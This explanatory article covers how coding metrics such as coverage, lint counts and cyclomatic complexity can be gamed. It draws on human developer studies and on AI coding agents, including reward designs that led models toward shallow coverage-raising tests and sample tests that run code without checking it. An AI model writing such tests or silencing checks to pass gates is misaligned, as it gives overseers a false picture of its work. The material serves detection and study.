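# How AI coding agents game software quality metrics and what detects it

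## What do coverage, lint and complexity metrics measure?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code repository, edits files and runs commands to finish a programming task. Software teams judge agents' code much as they judge human code, partly by numbers that tools compute, such as how much of a program its tests run, how many warnings a checking tool reports and how many decisions a function contains. Tools can produce these numbers in seconds for a codebase that a person would need weeks to read. But each number is a proxy for a quality that nobody can measure directly, and some ways of improving the number don't improve the quality.

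The Python function below, which computes a delivery fee, is small enough to show all three measures at work.

```python
def fee(weight, express, member):
    total = 5
    if weight > 10:
        total += 8
    if express:
        total *= 2
    if member:
        total -= 3
    return total
```

### Line and branch coverage

Coverage is the share of a program that runs when its tests run. Line coverage counts lines. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions. Each `if` has two, so the tests cover it fully only when its condition has been true at least once and false at least once.

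A single test that calls `fee(12, True, True)` makes all three conditions true and runs every line, and the function returns 23. Line coverage is 100%, but branch coverage is 3 out of 6 because no condition was false. A second test, `fee(1, False, False)`, returns 5 and covers the other three outcomes, which brings branch coverage to 100%.

Some tools combine line and branch counts into one percentage. *Branch coverage measurement*, a page in the manual for the Python tool coverage.py, defines the percentage as what ran divided by what could have run. With branch measurement on, coverage.py counts both lines and branch destinations. The first test alone then scores 12 out of 15 (nine lines, including the `def` line, plus six branch outcomes), or 80%, which is enough for a project that requires 80%.

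Neither test contains an assertion, a statement that compares the actual result with the expected one. Without assertions, a test fails only if the code crashes. If someone changes `total += 8` to `total -= 8`, the first call returns −9, both tests still pass, and both percentages stay at 100.

Assertions would catch that slip, but tests with assertions and full branch coverage can still miss bugs. *Structured Testing* (Watson and McCabe, 1996), a manual for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a function that should leave a variable unchanged. The function wrongly adds one if one condition is true and subtracts one if another is true. Two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, cover every branch but miss the bug because the two errors cancel. Tests of `fee` can miss a bug in the same way. Suppose they assert the correct answers, 23 and 5,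 and a developer mistakenly writes a surcharge of 7 and a member discount of 1. The first call still returns 23, since (5 + 7) × 2 − 1 = 23, and the second still returns 5. A third call, `fee(12, False, False)`, exposes the error because it returns 12 instead of 13.

Coverage is used as a proxy for thorough testing, but it is more reliable for finding untested code than for showing that code is well tested. Van Deursen (2013) explains in *Test Coverage* that at 50% coverage, half the code never runs during testing, but even 100% coverage doesn't show which values the tests used or whether they checked the results. Van Deursen recommends coverage as an aid to reviewing code and warns managers against using it as a performance target, since a few method calls without assertions are enough to raise it. As one remedy, the essay mentions planting small faults in the program and checking whether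 the tests catch them. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that make at least one test fail.

### Linters and type checkers

A linter reports violations of a fixed set of rules in code without running it. *Infinite-Instruct* (2025) lists what such tools detect: syntax errors, style deviations, "code smells" (patterns that often go with poor design), and sometimes slow code or security holes. A type checker also works without running the program, and looks for values of the wrong type. If `fee` declares `weight` as a number, a type checker such as mypy rejects the call `fee("12", True, True)` because `"12"` is text.

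*CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes lint tools as a way to keep code clean, reliable, secure and easy to maintain. The number of warnings is a loose proxy for these qualities, partly because warnings vary widely in severity. *Enhancing Code Quality with Generative AI* (2025) notes that they range from minor style issues to critical errors, and that programmers have long ignored them because many are false alarms. Removing ten warnings could mean fixing ten security holes or shortening ten lines.

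Code can also be well styled and still be wrong. The faulty version of `fee` with `total -= 8` breaks no common style rule and has no type error. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), an evaluation of openly available code models in many programming languages, found that Stable-Code-Instruct-3B had the best structural quality score but the weakest functional performance in the benchmark. One small model does not establish a general trade-off, but it shows that a model can score well on structure and poorly on function. Most of the lint findings in that evaluation concerned conventions and mild warnings, which matter more for maintenance than for whether the program works.

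### Cyclomatic complexity

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. It is calculated from a graph in which nodes are statements and edges are the possible steps from one statement to the next. With *e* edges and *n* nodes, the complexity is *e* − *n* + 2. The graph of `fee` has 10 edges and 8 nodes, so its complexity is 4. For simple code, counting the two-way decisions and adding one gives the same result, and `fee` has three such decisions. A decision with more than two outcomes adds one less than its number of outcomes. In many languages, an "and" inside a condition also adds one, because the program may skip the second half of the condition.

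"Independent" here means what it does in linear algebra. The three decisions in `fee` allow eight different routes, but four well-chosen ones are enough to generate the rest by addition and subtraction. Watson and McCabe therefore treat complexity as the number of tests to write, as well as a warning sign. For `fee` that means four tests, although two were enough for full branch coverage.

High cyclomatic complexity is a warning sign that code may contain errors and be hard to understand, test and change. Watson and McCabe cite studies in which more complex functions contained more errors, other things being equal. They also show that complexity differs from length. One of their examples has 282 lines and a complexity of 1, while another has 30 lines and a complexity of 28. McCabe originally recommended keeping each function at 10 or below, and Watson and McCabe report that some organisations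 have successfully used limits as high as 15.

The complexity measure applies to one function at a time, which is its main weakness as a proxy for readable code. The software writer Hillel Wayne points out in *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering* that splitting a program into too many small functions can make the whole harder to follow, even though each function scores well. The erosion index is the share of a codebase's size-weighted complexity that sits in functions above a complexity limit. It covers the whole codebase but still depends on where the function boundaries fall.

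### How the numbers reach a coding agent

A quality gate is an automatic check that a change must pass before anyone merges it. A gate may require a minimum coverage or forbid any fall in coverage, a rule that Van Deursen considers sensible for parts of a program with a history of bugs. It may also reject every warning. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents, reproduces one from a Rust project whose checks run the linter Clippy with warnings treated as errors. A gate can only pass or fail a change, so every change that meets the threshold gets the same result.

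Instruction files, with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, are a second channel, and agents load them at the start of a session. Kearns (2026) writes in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* that such a file can set out which commands to run and "what needs to be true before a change is complete". Of the 332 files classified by hand in *Agent READMEs*, 75.9% contained instructions about testing and 70.8% contained implementation details, including style. One file has instructions to run the formatter, mypy and the tests before pushing any code, and requires all the project's automatic checks to pass. Explicit demands about coverage seem to be rarer. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Ardic, Olsthoorn and Zaidman in which 249 of 300 repositories gave agents test commands, but far fewer gave guidance on coverage.

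Agents follow such instructions unevenly. Voria and colleagues turned instructions into small scripts and ran them on 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) by agents in 268 repositories. They could check 2,053 instructions this way. Agents followed the average instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied, but they followed most instructions either always (54.4%) or never (37.3%). The average for testing instructions was 49.2%. These figures are rough because a language model wrote the scripts, only 71.3% of a manually checked sample implemented their instruction correctly, and half of the instructions had three or fewer commits to test them against.

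An agent can also receive a metric's value while it works. In *Testuary* (2026), a system for generating tests, the agent edits and runs a set of tests. Once they pass, it may call a tool that measures line and branch coverage and lists the gaps, and it then revises the tests. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild programs from scratch, obtained some of its own tests from a similar loop, in which an agent repeatedly measured line coverage and wrote tests for uncovered code until the suite reached a threshold. Some of these tests were expected to have missing or trivially true assertions, so *ProgramBench* had the agent revise the tests that were flagged and discarded any test that a dummy program could pass. *CodeCureAgent* uses a similar loop for lint warnings. After each attempted repair, it builds the project, checks that the target warning is gone and no new one has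 appeared, and runs the tests.

The last route runs through training. In reinforcement learning a model produces many outputs, a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *ASTOR* (2026) trains a model on several coding tasks at once, and for writing unit tests the task reward is

reward = (line coverage + branch coverage) / 2,

with zero for tests that do not compile and −0.1 for output in the wrong format. Applied to `fee`, the formula gives 0.75 for the first call alone and the maximum of 1 for the pair. It has no term for assertions.

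Other training set-ups rely less on coverage. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, finds that systems that learn to write tests are mostly rewarded for what happens when the tests run, such as whether a test passes on correct code and fails on faulty code. Coverage is used mainly in fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to try to break it. *RM-RF* (2026) predicts from the code alone whether generated tests will compile, raise coverage and improve the mutation score, so that training can skip the slow step of running them. Static analysis is also used in training. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a framework, REAL, that combines program analysis with unit tests as feedback, and *Infinite-Instruct* reports that the makers of the Llama 3 models used linters when they prepared training data. This published research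 covers particular models and does not show that the companies behind the leading commercial agents reward coverage or clean lint reports.

### Goodhart's law

The popular form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's original remark, made in 1975 about monetary policy, was the narrower claim that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law's later history through Keith Hoskin's 1996 reformulation to Marilyn Strathern, who made it widely known in 1997.

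Goodhart's law covers two kinds of failure. In the first, people exploit the measure. Wayne's example is a team with a target for open bug reports that closes reports without fixing anything. In the second, everyone pursues the measure honestly, but it still fails because it only approximates the goal, and enough pressure pushes the work toward cases where the approximation is poor. Wayne calls these the weak and strong forms of the law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same terms to distinguish over-optimisation that is useless for the true goal from over-optimisation that harms it, so "exploitation" and "honest failure" are safer names for Wayne's two forms.

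Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe mechanisms behind both. Exploitation often takes the form they call metric manipulation, where someone sets the value of the measure directly and affects nothing else. Their example is a teacher who changes the grades, which does nothing for learning. The two calls to `fee` without assertions are of this kind. For honest failure their simplest model is

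*M* = *G* + noise,

where *G* is the true goal and *M* the measure. Choosing whatever has the highest *M* selects for a high *G* and also for a lucky draw of noise, so the winner is on average less good than its score. Nobody has to cheat. If a team picks the best covered of a hundred test suites, it will probably get a good one, but part of that suite's lead may come from code that happens to be easy to run. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

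Something close to honest failure turned up in training. The developers of *CVeDRL* (2026), a model that writes tests in order to check code, first used a reward that rose in a straight line with coverage. The model came to favour "happy-path" tests, in which all inputs are ordinary and nothing goes wrong, and it overlooked many boundary conditions, such as a weight of exactly 10 in `fee`. The developers blamed weak incentives at the top of the scale and changed the coverage term, one component of the reward, to

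*r* = (e^(α*c*) − 1) / (e^α − 1),

where *c* is the coverage and α sets how sharply the curve bends. With α at 3, for instance, the step from 90% to 100% coverage is worth 0.27 in place of 0.10. They report more balanced tests afterwards. The new term still depends only on coverage, however, so by itself it pushes the model towards code that is hard to reach without asking whether the test checks anything there.

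Attempts to fix a metric can make it easier to game. Watson and McCabe describe a developer who thought the standard complexity count was too harsh on statements with many parallel cases, and began dividing the complexity by the number of cases, with the stated aim of even treatment. Under the new formula, adding a ten-way decision that did nothing could reduce a function's complexity from 90 to a "modified" complexity of 10.

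### Gaming, justified exceptions and mistakes

Metric gaming means improving a measured value, or passing a check, without improving the quality it stands for. It need not be intentional. The definition is based on what a change does because a change to a file rarely shows why its author made it, and it is not always clear what intention would mean for an AI system. An agent that writes the two bare calls to `fee` has gamed the metric even if it sincerely reports "tests added, coverage now 100%".

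Some changes that look like gaming are legitimate. In coverage.py, the comment `pragma: no cover` removes code from the report. The manual gives good reasons to use it, such as excluding code that runs only during debugging or an `else` that can never execute because the condition is always true. These exclusions raise the coverage percentage without improving the tests, but they correct a misleading figure. Similarly, `pragma: no branch` marks a decision as always going one way. This is accurate for a loop that can exit only from inside its body. On the three conditions in `fee`, it would remove every missing-branch warning after a single call, even though each condition can be false. The comment is identical in both cases, so whether it is legitimate depends on the program.

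Linters and complexity limits both need exceptions because they sometimes flag acceptable code. The right response to a false alarm is a suppression, which is a comment or setting that tells the tool to ignore the warning. Watson and McCabe accept a long function made up of a single decision with many simple cases, because a reader can understand each case separately and splitting the function would make the program worse. They advise programmers to keep each function's complexity to 10 "or provide a written explanation of why the limit was exceeded". A written explanation gives a reviewer something to check that a bare suppression lacks.

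Mistakes are harder to separate from gaming. If an agent writes `weight >= 10` instead of `weight > 10`, the code wrongly adds a surcharge to a parcel of weight 10. This is an ordinary bug, because no metric improves as a result. A forgotten assertion is harder to classify, because the test raises coverage while checking nothing, just as a gamed test would. One such test among forty sound ones is probably carelessness, but inspecting that test alone can't confirm it.

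The code change shows which edit moved the number, for example new assertions or a new line in a settings file that lowers the threshold. An independent measure of quality, such as the mutation score or held-out tests that the agent cannot see, shows whether quality improved too. If someone claims an exception for unreachable code, a reviewer can test the claim by looking for an input that reaches that code.

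To test whether a coverage target leads an agent to write empty tests, researchers can give it the same tasks with and without a target, or with a lenient and a strict one, and count the empty tests. Carelessness should produce them at about the same rate in both conditions, while gaming in response to the target should increase with the pressure. A similar rate in both conditions doesn't rule out the metric's influence, however, because an agent whose training rewarded coverage might write empty tests out of habit, even without a target.

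Finished code also omits much of how an agent worked. Voria and colleagues excluded instructions such as "run the linter" because the resulting files don't show whether the agent followed them. A repository also can't show whether an agent saw a warning and worked around it or never ran the tool. Session logs can show this, where researchers have access to them, because they record the commands the agent ran and the output it received before it made the edit.

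## Do human developers game these metrics?

Human developers sometimes raise these numbers without improving their code, but it is unclear how often. Researchers have mostly counted related habits, such as ignoring a failed coverage check, leaving code out of the coverage report or silencing lint warnings, and developers can have good reasons for each of these. The evidence that developers write tests that check nothing is mostly anecdotal, and there is even less evidence that they game complexity limits.

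Many of the findings describe tolerance, which differs from both gaming and a legitimate exception. A developer who tolerates a problem sees it, accepts it and does not change the measurement. For example, merging a change despite a failed coverage check bypasses a quality gate, but the coverage report still shows the drop, which gaming would hide.

### Failed coverage checks

Codecov is a service that measures coverage for each pull request (a proposed change that others review before merging) and marks the request with a failed check if coverage falls short of the project's standard. In *Running a Red Light*, Sterk, Wessel and colleagues (2024) asked Codecov users why they ignore these failed checks. In December 2021 they emailed 2,000 people, drawn at random from 11,000 with more than 100 commits and recent activity. Of the 278 who completed the survey, 135 mainly contributed code and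 143 mainly maintained projects, which includes reviewing other people's changes. Nine never used coverage information on GitHub and skipped the main questions.

More than 80% of respondents said that they at least sometimes ignore a failed check, maintainers slightly more often than contributors. Respondents also answered an open question about when they would do so. The table shows the share of each group that gave each reason, and one person could give several.

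| Reason for ignoring a failed coverage check | Contributors | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| The change in coverage is trivial | 24% | 28% |
| Merging the change is more urgent | 27% | 20% |
| The code is hard to test | 24% | 22% |
| The failure has nothing to do with the change | 21% | 24% |
| Someone will add tests later | 16% | 14% |
| Better coverage is not worth the effort | 12% | 6% |
| The project ensures quality by other means | 9% | 7% |
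| The code is not for production yet | 7% | 6% |
| A strict check might scare contributors away | 1% | 6% |
| The gap in coverage is justified | 0% | 1% |

Some of these failures are false alarms, and developers can legitimately override them. Suppose tests run 900 of a project's 1,000 lines, and a developer deletes 100 of those 900. Coverage falls from 90% to 88.9%, although the tests cover the remaining code as well as before. One respondent had seen coverage change after an edit to documentation alone.

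Developers who cited urgency, difficult code or plans for later fixes tolerate a known gap in the tests and merge anyway, often for sensible reasons such as getting a critical repair to users quickly. The survey can't show whether they ever added the promised tests.

None of the ten reasons is gaming, because the coverage figure doesn't change. Being able to ignore a check may even make gaming less tempting, since a developer who can merge anyway has little need to write an empty test. A check that nobody can override removes that option. Respondents ranked a failed check that prevents automatic merging as by far the strongest incentive to improve coverage, but Sterk and colleagues did not examine the tests that people write under such pressure.

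In one answer, instead of merging despite the failure, the project would tell the contributor how to make the tool ignore the uncovered line or file, provided there was a good reason. The code and its tests are the same either way, but once the tool ignores the line or file, the coverage figure no longer reflects the gap.

The survey question most relevant to gaming was how often people write tests with "just" the intent to improve coverage. Most respondents said that they do. This describes their motive, and the resulting tests may still be good. For example, a developer who notices that no test of the delivery-fee function `fee` covers light parcels might add `assert fee(1, False, False) == 5` only to raise the coverage percentage, but the test would still catch a wrong base price.

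The respondents' most common complaint about coverage tools, from 19% of each group, was that people mistake coverage for quality. One person who made this complaint wrote that the tools can encourage shoddy tests written to raise coverage. These are impressions of what other people do, and some of the 19% may not have mentioned bad tests.

Maintainers said they were more likely to approve a pull request that improves coverage, but contributors generally did not find that such requests got through faster. If the maintainers are right, contributors have an incentive to raise coverage, but many of them haven't noticed it.

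These results are all self-reported. Only about 14% of those invited completed the survey, and people with strong views on coverage may have been more likely to reply. All the respondents were recruited through GitHub and had worked on projects that use Codecov, so the results may not apply to a company where managers set a coverage target and employees can't override it.

### Tests that only run the code

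Testing experts have warned for decades that coverage targets produce empty tests. Brian Marick, a software tester, gave an early warning in his 1999 paper *How to Misuse Code Coverage*. Its central advice, quoted in *Flaws in coverage measurement*, is that coverage tools help only "if they're used to enhance thought, not replace it."

Marick's reasoning is that if a test suite has a weakness that coverage can detect, it probably has others that coverage can't. Martin Fowler, a writer on software design, quotes him on this in a 2012 essay also called *Test Coverage*. Suppose nobody has tested `fee` with a light parcel. The uncovered branch suggests that the tester never thought about the weight limit, and so probably never tried a parcel of exactly 10 either. A developer who takes the hint will test both cases, but one who only wants higher coverage can add a bare call to `fee(1, False, False)`.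 That call covers the branch and removes the hint, while the case of exactly 10 remains untested.

Fowler expects careful testing to produce coverage in the upper 80s or 90s, but would suspect that a team with 100% coverage was writing tests just to raise the number. A high number alone therefore doesn't show whether it came from good habits or from a target. Fowler also describes a milder failure than tests without assertions, in which people working to a target write many tests for things that rarely go wrong, and these distract them from testing what matters.

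Van Deursen's *Test Coverage* warns that tests written to raise coverage are weak, give a false sense of confidence and undermine the team's attitude to testing. If a team reaches 90% coverage with empty tests, its coverage report no longer shows which code still needs real ones. This concern is consistent with a result summarised in Wilson's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), that coverage is a poor predictor of how many faults a test suite detects once the suite's size is taken into account.

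These warnings are expert opinion, but the software consultancy Industrial Logic describes an actual case. Senior managers had pushed a team hard to reach at least 85% coverage, and half the team spent ten weeks adding tests to existing code. The author, whom the company had asked to review the tests, found hundreds that called a method, made no assertion and ignored any error. A Python version of such a test for `fee` would look like this.

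```python
def test_fee():
    try:
        fee(12, True, True)
    except Exception:
        pass
```

The test runs every line of `fee` but is weaker than a bare call, because it passes even if the function crashes. The team's tests also used unrealistic inputs, such as a null (an empty value) wherever that was enough to raise coverage. If the Python test called `fee` with `None` as the weight, the function would crash at its first comparison and the test would still pass. Assertions alone would not have fixed such tests, because the system would handle a null only if something else had already gone wrong. The reviewer told management that the tests were worthless.

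Judged by its effects, this was gaming, because coverage reached the target while the tests could detect almost nothing. Laziness is a poor explanation, since half the team spent ten weeks on the work and could have written many useful tests in that time. Industrial Logic suggests that a team without the skills or tools to fix the underlying problem may fall into such habits unintentionally. The account covers a single team and doesn't establish what the developers believed they were doing.

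Reaching 100% coverage with such tests is harder than is usually assumed. *100% coverage is not that trivial* (2025), a post on the programming blog blog.ploeh.dk, considers code that looks up a record in a database by its ID. A test with a freshly generated ID covers the branch for "no such record". Covering the other branch requires a record whose ID the test knows, so the developer has to set up a working database with data in it. The result is an integration test, which exercises several parts of a system together, and adding a useful assertion to it takes little extra work. A target of 85% is easier to game, because a team can leave the difficult branches uncovered and make up the total with easy code.

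*Artificial Code Coverage* (2024), a personal blog post on michaelgr.netlify.app, recommends that developers run the last 1 or 2 percent of a program's code without testing it, after other remedies have dealt with the rest. Its example is a default case that the program can never reach. According to the post, coverage tools can generally exclude a whole function but not a single line, so the developer makes the tests call the leftover code instead, "not in order to test it". For code that needs no test, this corrects a misleading figure much as an exclusion would. However, it is harder to review, because an artificial call looks like a test, while an exclusion comment shows that the code is untested. The argument also doesn't apply to coverage.py, which can exclude a single line.

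Three Google engineers, Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), advise against setting one coverage target for every product. They would let the code's owners decide, based on how critical the code is, how often it will change and how long it will live. A uniform target puts the same pressure on a short-lived script as on a payment system, and the script's owners have the least reason to respond with serious tests. This advice doesn't show how often developers write empty tests instead. To count them, someone would have to inspect the tests written before and after a team adopts a target, and Industrial Logic's account describes only the tests written afterwards.

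### Code left out of the coverage report

A developer can also raise the coverage percentage by excluding code from the measurement. *What Code is Deliberately Excluded From Test Coverage, and Why?* (Wilson, 2021) summarises Andre Hora's 2021 study of this practice in 55 Python projects. Hora found 534 deliberate exclusions across 20 of the projects (36%). Most of the excluded code was in conditional statements (42%) or error-handling code (29%).

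Excluding untested code raises coverage without any new tests. If tests run 800 of 1,000 statements, coverage is 80%. Excluding 100 of the 200 statements that never ran raises it to 88.9% (800 of 900). *Excluding code from test coverage* (Hora, 2023), a longer version of the study, confirmed that exclusions can reduce the number of statements that tests are supposed to cover.

Whether 88.9% is a more accurate figure than 80% depends on which hundred statements were excluded. Developers often excluded code that can't run, code that runs only during debugging, and code for a particular platform. Tests run on Linux will never reach a branch that handles Windows, so counting that branch against them would be misleading. The case for excluding defensive code, which guards against situations that should never occur, is less clear. Some of it is unreachable, but some handles rare events such as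 a full disk, and a bug there may go unnoticed until the disk is full.

Hora also looked in code comments and commit messages for the developers' reasons for excluding code. The most common were that the code was already untested (22%), low-level (20%) or complex (15%). "Already untested" is the weakest justification, because coverage reports are meant to reveal untested code, and excluding it hides the gap and raises the coverage figure. Complex code is harder to test, but testing it is also more valuable, given the studies that found more errors in complex functions. Low-level code, such as code that accesses hardware directly, may be impossible to run in an ordinary test environment, or it may only be inconvenient.

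These shares can't be converted into a rate of gaming. A developer may have excluded untested code because they planned to test it later or because another team tests it in a different way. The method also depends on what developers wrote in comments, and someone who excludes code to get past a gate has little reason to say so there.

The timing of the exclusions is only weak evidence of why developers added them. About 75% were present when the code was first created, and developers added the rest after a median of 24 days. The early exclusions may have been planned, but they could also be reactions to poor coverage, because a developer can run the coverage tool before committing the code, see the gap and exclude the untested code at once. In the project's history, that exclusion would appear to have been there from the start.

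Wilson also describes spending eight months on tests for a web application, which brought coverage above 90%. A year after Wilson left, the other developers had disabled tests one by one as they modified features, until coverage was so low that they stopped reporting it. They may have been getting around the requirement that all tests pass, since disabling a failing test satisfies it without repairing anything, but they obviously weren't gaming coverage. Some of the tests may also have been out of date because the features they checked had changed on purpose. The developers should have updated or replaced any such tests, and the fall in coverage suggests that they often didn't.

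Hora proposed that coverage tools should require an explanation for each exclusion. The monitoring company Datadog offers a lint rule for C# that warns when an exclusion has no stated reason. Its example of acceptable code gives the reason "Code used by some flaky test that will be removed soon". (A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code.) The rule can check that a reason exists, but a person still has to judge whether the reason is good and whether the planned removal happened.

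### Silenced lint warnings

The most detailed evidence on linters comes from Java. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) studied 1,425 open-source projects that use FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs, two linters that look for likely bugs. Developers can silence warnings from these tools with an annotation in the code, beside the class, method or field it applies to, or with rules in a separate configuration file. They found suppressions in the configuration files of 168 projects and in the annotations of 91, with 20 projects using both.

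Most of the projects therefore had no suppressions that the search could find, but they may still have had unfixed warnings. If warnings don't block a merge, developers can ignore them (tolerance), which leaves no trace in the code. Suppression becomes more attractive when a gate blocks any merge with warnings, because developers can no longer ignore them.

To find out what developers were silencing, two of the researchers examined random samples of 368 configuration suppressions and 340 annotations, along with the code each one applied to. They labelled each case independently, agreeing on 84% of the configuration suppressions and 91% of the annotations, and then discussed their disagreements.

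| What the silenced warning was | Configuration files | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| False positive: the tool reported a problem that was not there | 5% | 4% |
| Technical debt: a real problem that was easy to fix | 14% | 28% |
| Technical debt: a real problem that needed major rework | 13% | 6% |
| Wrong assumption: the pattern was there but needed no change | 40% | 34% |
| Test code, where the rule made little sense | 7% | 16% |
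| Outside the scope of the analysis, such as generated files | 21% | 11% |

Technical debt, meaning known shortcomings that developers leave for later, accounts for 27% of the configuration suppressions and 34% of the annotations. These cases fit the effect-based definition of metric gaming because the developer removed a correct warning from the results without changing the code. The 28% of annotations that hid an easy fix are especially strong examples, since some of those fixes may have taken little longer than writing the annotation.

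The motive is harder to establish. Liargkovas and colleagues suggest that an annotation may serve as a reminder to fix the problem later. Developers may also have lacked time or money, or not understood the warning. A correct warning may also be minor, and a team with a more serious bug to fix can reasonably postpone it. Whatever the reason, suppressing the warning lowers the warning count without fixing the problem.

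The researchers judged the remaining 73% and 66% of suppressions legitimate because they hid nothing that needed fixing. One example is a suppressed warning about a Java class that defines when two of its objects are equal but doesn't define a matching hash code, a number that some data structures use to find objects quickly. The warning is accurate, but the omission may not matter for the way the program uses the class. In other cases, the suggested fix would have complicated correct code for little benefit.

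Earlier studies estimated that between 18% and 86% of all warnings are false positives, depending on the tool. Liargkovas and colleagues conclude that silenced warnings are less likely to be false alarms than one might expect, but they define false alarms narrowly. A developer would probably also call a warning based on a wrong assumption a false alarm, and together the two categories make up 45% of the configuration suppressions and 38% of the annotations.

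Many of the legitimate suppressions are still a sign of a badly configured tool. Test code often breaks rules meant for production code, for instance by deliberately passing a bad value. Developers tended to silence the resulting warnings one at a time with annotations, although a single setting could have made the tool skip the tests. This makes gaming harder to detect, because a long list of suppressions may only mean that nobody adjusted the settings.

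Developers also tended to keep their suppressions narrow. Of the 8,298 suppressions in configuration files, 1,002 applied to a whole project, 3,391 to a class and 2,873 to a method. This is some evidence that developers weren't silencing warnings indiscriminately, since a team that cared only about the warning count could switch off a rule everywhere. Security warnings made up just 4% of the configuration suppressions. The researchers see this as a hopeful sign that developers take security seriously, but the tools may also produce fewer security warnings.

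The percentages are less precise than the sample sizes suggest. The researchers chose those sizes for a margin of error of five percentage points, which assumes that the cases are independent. But one configuration rule can silence several kinds of warning, and the researchers counted each kind separately, so 5,139 rules became 8,298 suppressions. A few projects with broad rules may therefore strongly influence the result. The labels also come from outsiders who worked from the code and could not ask the developers.

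The study covers two related tools for one language. Python and JavaScript programmers use linters with different rules, many of them about style, and may silence their warnings for different reasons. Liargkovas and colleagues therefore call for research on other tools and languages.

### Complexity limits

None of these studies measured what developers do when a function exceeds a complexity limit. The evidence consists of examples and expert opinion, such as Wayne's warning about programs split into too many small functions. Watson and McCabe describe a single real case, in which a developer changed the formula because it seemed too harsh.

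The suspected form of gaming is splitting a function only to pass a complexity limit. The function `fee` has a complexity of 4. Under a limit of 3, a developer could move the first two conditions into `fee_part1` and the last into `fee_part2`, and have `fee` call one after the other. The three functions would have complexities of 3, 2 and 1, so all would pass. The program would make the same decisions, but a reader would have to look in three places to follow them. If the developer instead moved the last condition into a function called `apply_member_discount`, and other parts of the shop used it too, the split could be a real improvement. The complexity scores alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

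Researchers could look for an effect of complexity limits in the distribution of scores. Suppose, using invented figures, that projects without a limit have 85 functions with a complexity of 10, 72 with a complexity of 11, and steadily fewer at each higher score. If similar projects with a limit of 10 had 130 functions at 10 and only 15 at 11, the limit would very probably have changed how people write code. Economists use the same method to study how people respond to tax thresholds, where a cluster of incomes just below a threshold shows that it affects behaviour.

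Such a cluster would not by itself be evidence of gaming, since honest simplification would also move functions from 11 to 10. Telling the two apart would require examining the changes that brought the functions within the limit. A new function with a single caller, a meaningless name and a long list of values passed in from the old one would suggest a mechanical split. A researcher could also ask programmers to explain or modify the old and new versions, without telling them which came first, and record how long they take and how many mistakes they make.

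The evidence is better for an indirect effect, in which complex code leads developers to make exceptions to other metrics. In Hora's study, complexity was a reason for 15% of the exclusions from coverage. In the survey by Sterk and colleagues, 24% of contributors and 22% of maintainers would ignore a failed coverage check if the code was hard to test. A team that looks only at its coverage figure could therefore miss the functions that most need attention.

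### Human patterns to compare with coding agents

In the human studies, Sterk and colleagues counted people, Hora counted projects and exclusions, and Liargkovas and colleagues counted suppressions. None of them gave developers a task and a target and recorded how often the developers gamed the target. Comparing their percentages directly with a coding agent's failure rate would therefore be misleading. The patterns are comparable, because most of them leave a visible trace in the code or its history.

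| Pattern | Trace in the project | Evidence from human developers |
|---|---|---|
| Merging despite a failed check | A merged change with a failed status | Survey: more than 80% ignore failed checks at least sometimes, mostly as tolerance |
| Running code without checking results | New tests with no assertions, or tests that ignore errors | Expert warnings and a detailed account of one team |
| Excluding code that could be tested | A new exclusion comment or setting | Repository study: 20 of 55 projects exclude code, often with good reason |
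| Disabling tests that fail | Deleted or skipped tests | One developer's experience |
| Silencing a correct warning | A new annotation or configuration rule | Hand-labelled samples: 27% and 34% of suppressions |
| Splitting a function only to meet a limit | New functions with one caller and no clear purpose | Expert opinion |
| Changing the measure itself | An altered formula, threshold or rule | One developer's change to the complexity formula |

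Many of the surveyed human developers could merge a change despite a failed check, or promise to add tests later. An agent told to make every check pass, with no permission to override one, can do neither. It can improve the code, report that it could not finish, or use one of the other patterns in the table.

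## Do coding agents write tests that raise coverage but check little?

Coding agents do write tests that run code without checking the result, but in the largest comparison with human developers, such tests were rarer in pull requests that involved an agent than in those that didn't. Agents seem to use mocks (stand-ins for real components during a test) somewhat more often than people do, but the evidence doesn't show that their tests catch fewer bugs as a result. No one has counted how often agents use other low-value patterns, such as leaving untested code out of the coverage report.

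Most of the evidence comes from public GitHub projects, where agents leave traces such as a branch name or a co-author line in a commit. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests that add or modify a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Part of the rise reflects a change in which agents people used. All the January pull requests came from Devin, whose rate stayed near a third. OpenAI's Codex, which dominated later, went from 31% in May to 58% in July. Haque and colleagues identified test files mainly by name and did not assess what the tests did.

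### Tests without assertions

The simplest low-value test is a bare call, like the ones discussed earlier.

```python
def test_express_member():
    fee(12, True, True)
```

In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) looked for tests without checks in 114,134 Java pull requests that 391 projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. They counted a test as having a check if it contained an assertion, verified how the code used a mock, or declared that it expected an error. Of the tests added in pull requests that involved an agent, 6.4% had no check, compared with 10.6% in the other pull requests. Among tests of equal length in the same project, the odds of having a check were still 1.71 times as high when an agent was involved.

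The true gap may be smaller, because the count ignored checks made inside helper functions, which human-written tests called slightly more often (24.8% against 20.6%). The human group also contains any pull request whose author used an agent without leaving a trace. The study covers only merged changes, so reviewers may already have rejected or repaired the agents' tests that checked the least.

Most tests without checks also came from a few pull requests. In a typical pull request, with or without an agent, almost every test had a check. Occasional forgetfulness would spread the tests without checks more evenly, so the clustering suggests a common cause. It could be a habit of the agent, an instruction, or a project that keeps its checks in helper functions.

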